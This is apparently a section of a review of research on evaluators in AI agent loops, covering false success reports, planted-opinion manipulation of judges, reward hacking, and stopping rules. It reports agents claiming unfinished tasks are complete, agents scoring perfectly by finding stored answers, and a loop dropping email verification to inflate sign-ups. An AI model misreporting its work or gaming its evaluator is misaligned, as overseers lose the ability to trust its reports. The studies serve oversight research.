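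Parallel work also saves time when the parts are independent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth external force drives the fluid. If all the agents ran throughout, one agent working at the same speed would have needed about 100 years. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

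Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran their own groups of coding agents on problems in optimisation and physical science. They supplied papers and tools but no scientific ideas, and required a fresh agent to review every result. They found no major scientific error in the part of the output they have checked. The agents produced the work in a few weeks, but Gusev and Bernal Neira expect a full review to take months. Similarly, Danus often finished a proof in a day or two, but human experts then needed a week or two to check it.

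## How evaluators go wrong inside a loop

Experts usually check the work of a system like Danus only after the agents have finished. Until then, the evaluator determines which drafts count as finished, what the generator changes and when the loop ends. It can get any of these wrong, and because each round builds on the previous verdict, a small mistake can grow into a large one.

### Accepting unfinished work

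Agents often report that a task is complete when it isn't, and evaluators often accept these reports. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this by testing 27 models as evaluators of computer-using agents, which operate websites, phone apps and desktop programs by clicking and typing. The test set contained 1,019 recorded runs, of which 57 per cent had failed. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The evaluators had no tools and received the agent's reasoning and actions as text, along with the last five screenshots.

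Accepting an incomplete task made up two thirds of the evaluators' errors and was every model's most common error. The table shows five of the models. The hard set consists of 284 runs, most of which the human labellers initially disagreed on.

| Evaluator | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs rejected | Hard set: successful runs accepted | Hard set: failed runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
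| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

Passing Opus's check multiplies the odds that a run succeeded by about 8 on the full set, but by only 2.3 on the hard set. Many failed runs in the hard set end with the agent reporting success.

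Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators rely more on the agent's account than on the screen. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7 per cent of verdicts. Choosing different screenshots moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5 to 7 per cent of verdicts, about as many as running the same evaluator twice on the same input. But the text also includes a record of the agent's actions, and removing only the agent's reasoning lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen showed that extra screenshots add little, but it didn't show that evaluators ignore the screen.

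Longer reasoning improved the weakest evaluator by a few points and the strongest by almost nothing. A majority vote of three top models cost several times as much as the best single model but beat it by only about one point, because the models tended to misjudge the same runs.

Training had a much larger effect. Training a small open model on about 97,000 examples whose verdicts strong evaluators had agreed on, and then further on false claims of success, raised the share of failed runs it rejected from 59.9 to 86.0 per cent. Judging the full set cost $1.36 with the trained model, compared with about $100 for Opus.

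However, the share of successful runs it accepted fell from 98.9 to 86.6 per cent. The trained model is clearly the better filter, but under the revision formula, which model does better depends on how often the generator is right. With the earlier fix and breakage rates (0.6 and 0.5), the trained model would raise a generator's accuracy from 50 to 72 per cent, compared with 68 for the untrained model. If the generator is right 80 per cent of the time, the trained model would raise its accuracy to 85 per cent and the untrained model to 87.

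### Opinions planted in the evaluator's context

An evaluator with tools can check the agent's account for itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether such evaluators trust what they find. Four models each judged about 980 pieces of work and could run code, query databases and inspect files while doing so. The work came from five test sets in which a program had already established the right verdict.

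Each model judged every item three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a short note in which a supposed expert gave the opposite verdict, and had the model judge the item three more times.

About a quarter of the correct verdicts became wrong when the note was added. The rate was 11 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 38 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, although Opus had been slightly more accurate without the note. In the worst combination of model and test set, 36 of 47 correct verdicts changed. The next table separates negative notes on good work from positive notes on bad work.

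| Test set | Correct passes turned into fails | Correct fails turned into passes |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Organising files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command-line tasks | 28% | 5% |
| Repairing software | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five sets, the models were easier to persuade to reject good work. Brown and colleagues suggest that the software repairs were an exception because they came with passing tests, which made them harder to reject.

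Both directions matter because a loop can contain both favorable and unfavorable opinions. If the evaluator reads the generator's claim to have finished, it may accept bad work and end the loop. It may also reject a draft that is now right because it read a rejection from an earlier round, and the generator may then spoil the draft by revising it. In a related test of only Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model also deferred to notes attributed to an earlier language-model judge, though less than to notes attributed to an expert.

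In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The evaluator counted the records, checked their contents and confirmed that the work was correct, but then failed it, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." A panel of models judged that in about 70 per cent of the two Claude models' harmful verdict changes, the evaluator had likewise reached the right conclusion and then overridden it. The two smaller models more often stopped checking early or invented a reason to change their verdict.

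The Claude models also changed correct verdicts more often when they investigated for longer. The longer investigation may not be the cause, since an evaluator may keep checking because it has found evidence against the note.

After even a hesitant remark from someone who had only skimmed the work, evaluators changed 8 per cent of their correct verdicts to wrong ones. Some of those changes may be due to chance, given how often Sun and colleagues' evaluators changed their verdicts when simply run again.

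Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Sonnet. The best was one line telling the evaluator not to defer to any stated verdict. With this line added, the note turned 5 per cent of correct verdicts wrong, down from 18 per cent, but it also corrected only 12 per cent of wrong verdicts, down from 30 per cent.

The instruction still seems worthwhile, because most verdicts are right to begin with. Suppose 750 of 1,000 verdicts are right and a note contradicts every one of the 1,000. Without the instruction, the notes turn 135 right verdicts wrong and 75 wrong verdicts right, a net loss of 60. With it, they turn about 38 right verdicts wrong and 30 wrong verdicts right, a net loss of about 8. Brown and colleagues wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note it had to resist, so it may work less well against other kinds. Requiring the evaluator to cite evidence for each criterion reduced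 the share of right verdicts turned wrong only from 18 to 16 per cent.

### Criticism that the generator cannot use

A correct rejection helps only if the generator can act on the criticism that comes with it. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) studied this with TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in code. The generator had to make a requested change to an existing drawing, such as removing a shark's teeth, and leave the rest alone. In each of up to five rounds, an evaluator compared the old and new versions, gave a score and wrote feedback. Eight people then rated the drawings.

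The researchers examined 138 revisions by hand. Some feedback was wrong because the evaluator described something that wasn't in the drawing or misunderstood the request. Other feedback was correct but of little use. It was too vague to show where the fault was, named the fault without suggesting a change, left out some faults, or criticised other parts of the drawing instead of addressing the original request.

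The generator also sometimes ignored good feedback, or responded to it with changes that had no visible effect, such as reformatting the code or shifting the whole picture. Most revisions left the quality of the drawing unchanged, mainly because the weaker of the two generators, Qwen3-VL-30B, couldn't carry out the advice.

Reux and colleagues tested whether the criticism helped by replacing it with the same message every round, that the change had not been applied. Qwen began with 20 to 24 perfect drawings out of 100. The fixed message raised this to between 28 and 30, about as much as Qwen's own feedback did, so the content of Qwen's criticism seems to have added almost nothing beyond a request to try again. Feedback from a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, raised the number to between 33 and 36.

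When Gemini was the generator, accurate stopping helped more than criticism. About 75 of its drawings were perfect at the start, and its own feedback added only a few more. The fixed message made its results worse because the loop kept prompting it to change drawings that were mostly already right. The best result, 85, came from an evaluator that wrote no criticism. It scored each drawing by its similarity to ones that people had already marked as perfect, so it mostly stopped the loop at the right time. No developer would have those perfect drawings in advance, so 85 shows how much accurate stopping is worth, not what a working system would achieve.

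An evaluator that split the request into separate properties and another that used image-analysis tools did no better than a plain prompt. Reux and colleagues recommend using the evaluator mainly as a critic if the generator is weak, and mainly to decide when to stop the loop if the generator is strong.

### Repetition favours what the evaluator likes

Even small evaluator errors can skew the results of a loop that runs for many rounds. Each score reflects the draft's quality plus some error, so a harness that keeps the highest-scoring draft favours both good work and overrated work. If quality and error vary equally from draft to draft, and both follow a bell curve, about half of the winner's lead in score comes from error. Feedback can increase that share by showing the generator what the evaluator rewards. Once the easy improvements are gone, exploiting the evaluator's errors may be the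 simplest way to raise the score.

In an early example from 2024, Pan and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise essays in response to another model's judgments. The evaluator's scores rose while the actual quality of the essays stagnated or fell, according to the summary in Park and Choi's *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026).

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven failures from several months of running similar loops on contracts, legal compliance and code quality. In these loops, one model rewrites another model's instructions, and the harness keeps the new version if it scores at least as well as the old one.

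In one case, a loop rewrote the instructions of a model that rated software from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced all the rating criteria with a placeholder, and the model stopped producing ratings. The harness recorded a 3 for each missing rating. Because human ratings tended to be near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the harness adopted the broken instructions.

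In another case, a data-processing bug had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant, including one that lacked required tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the harness counted the report as a false alarm, and the loop deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. Outside a loop, the bug would have produced one wrong score, but here it made the agent worse.

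A third loop adapted the wording of an agent's explanations to the evaluator's preferences. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent did not get better at finding defects.

Wahi argues that language-model judges should advise and fixed rules should determine the final decision. But only the third failure came from a language model's judgment. The other two came from ordinary software and a wrong label, so fixed rules need testing too.

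Wahi first tried to improve the software-rating model by rewriting its criteria. After four rewrites, the model matched the reference ratings on 23 of 54 code collections, down from 25 at the start. Requiring it to write its reasons before its score raised the number of matches to 28. This change is easy to try, but the net gain was three collections, and 39 of the 54 reference ratings came from another model.

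The redesigned system runs mechanical checks on each rewrite, asks a language model to review it, then repeats the tests and restores the old version if the score falls. Wahi counts 13 interventions in about 50 rounds. Six of these undid changes that the reviewing model had approved, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. The total overstates how much the automatic checks achieved, because it includes the deleted rating criteria, which Wahi says only a human audit caught, and two rejections that occurred because the rewriting model had been given looser limits than the checks enforced.

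As another safeguard, Wahi now deliberately plants impossible cases and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate. The idea came from a test case that accidentally had a wrong official answer, one no honest analysis would produce. Some agents still scored 100 per cent on that set, which revealed that they had found stored answers. With those answers removed, the score was 68.1 per cent.

Wahi also keeps some test cases out of the loop to check whether an improvement is real. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases the loop used and by 10.5 on the 19 it didn't. The gain on the unused cases is encouraging, but it amounts to only two cases.

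### An evaluator that reads outside records

All of these safeguards rely on test cases with known answers. Some goals have no such answers, and the evidence of success exists only outside the agent's files and messages. Park and Choi propose an evaluator that runs as a separate process and doesn't read the agent's transcript. It would check the company's database, the code's version history, web traffic and a log that the agent can't overwrite. If nothing had improved, it would leave a written rejection that the agent must read before its next round.

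Their experiment tested a much simpler version. An agent edited a website to increase sign-ups, and a simulator that the agent couldn't access calculated how many people would sign up. The researchers changed the evaluator but kept the agent and task the same. They tested each evaluator in three runs of six rounds, starting from about 33 sign-ups.

| Basis of the verdict | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Real improvements accepted | Final sign-ups |
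|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 100% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model's reading of the files and changes | 44% | 63% | 86.7 |
| The simulated sign-up count | 0% | 100% | 113.0 |

The agent described every change as an improvement, so an evaluator that trusted its reports accepted everything. In one run, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three rounds. The agent then added customer quotes and a form that seemed sensible but put people off, and the count fell to 91.

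The stronger model was more critical, but passing its check multiplied the odds of a real improvement by only about 1.6. It could read every file, but nothing in them showed how the simulated users would react. On a second task, whose five requirements were visible in the files, the same evaluator never wrongly accepted anything. Outside records are therefore most useful when the work itself doesn't show whether it succeeded.

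The zero in the last row is true by definition, because the evaluator used the same count that defined an improvement. The simulator also removed chance from the comparison, which isn't possible on a real website. With 1,000 visitors per round and a sign-up rate of 10 per cent, chance would typically change the count by about 13 between rounds. Several of the changes in the experiment were smaller than that, so an evaluator using real counts would approve some changes that didn't help and reject some that did, unless it had far more visitors.

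The experiment also didn't test databases or version history. Park and Choi report that a similar design helped in one real deployment, but they had nothing to compare it with.

An outside record can also measure the wrong thing, like a test an agent has written badly. When the agent removed the email verification step, the sign-up count rose and the outside evaluator accepted the change. The stronger model had rejected a similar change because it would only add unverified accounts. A loop that uses outside records can still optimise against its evaluator if the records don't measure what the user wants.

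### When to stop

Each new attempt gives the evaluator another chance to accept a wrong draft. If the evaluator passes 5 per cent of wrong drafts and the generator can't do the task at all, there is a 64 per cent chance that a wrong draft passes within 20 independent rounds. In the loop on medical images, most of the cases that started out wrong had passed at least once by the fifth round.

A late acceptance also deserves less trust than an early one. Suppose a loop works on 1,000 tasks. On half of them, each draft has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, and on the other half every draft is wrong. The evaluator passes 90 per cent of correct drafts and 10 per cent of wrong ones.

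| Round | Drafts accepted | Share of these that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 86% |
| 2 | 141 | 66% |
| 3 | 66 | 37% |
| 4 | 43 | 15% |
| 5 | 34 | 5% |

The evaluator is equally accurate in every round, but feasible tasks leave the loop early and impossible ones stay, so later acceptances are more likely to be wrong. A generator that adapts to the feedback can make this worse.

Hegazy and colleagues designed their stopping rule for this problem. In each round, the rule compares the evaluator's latest scores with the scores of right and wrong drafts from the same round of past runs, and turns the comparison into a number measuring the evidence that the new draft is right. The calculation ensures that this number averages at most 1 for wrong drafts, so at most one wrong draft in 500 can reach 500.

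Suppose the user accepts a 10 per cent risk of stopping on a wrong draft, and the loop may run for 50 rounds. Dividing the risk equally gives each round 0.2 per cent, or one in 500, so a draft must score at least 500 to pass. The total risk is then at most 10 per cent.

Such a high bar would reject almost every draft. A draft's number can be at most one more than the number of wrong drafts in the log for that round, so with 100 past runs no single draft could reach 500. Hegazy and colleagues therefore use a second set of past runs to find how far they can lower the bar and still keep the guarantee.

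For a loop that returns one draft, the guarantee limits the probability, across all runs, that a run ends by accepting a wrong draft. A 10 per cent limit doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the returned drafts are right. If only a fifth of runs return anything, that limit would allow half of the returned drafts to be wrong.

The guarantee holds however the generator adapts during a run, provided the run comes from the same conditions as the logged runs. A new model, a different prompt or harder tasks could break it, a limitation that Hegazy and colleagues acknowledge.

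One simulation gradually shifted the evaluator's preference from right answers to wrong ones over 50 rounds. With the risk limit set at 10 per cent, the loop stopped on a wrong answer 8.2 per cent of the time. Achieving this rate required 600 labelled runs, or 30,000 labelled drafts.

The rule was also tested on protein design, where a program that needs little compute scored each design and AlphaFold 3, which needs more, determined whether it was right. The rule used 299 past runs of 30 rounds each, or nearly 9,000 AlphaFold 3 labels. The loop also returned fewer designs under stricter risk limits. This tradeoff may be reasonable for a laboratory that runs the same kind of search thousands of times, but a developer building a single application would have no such log of past runs.
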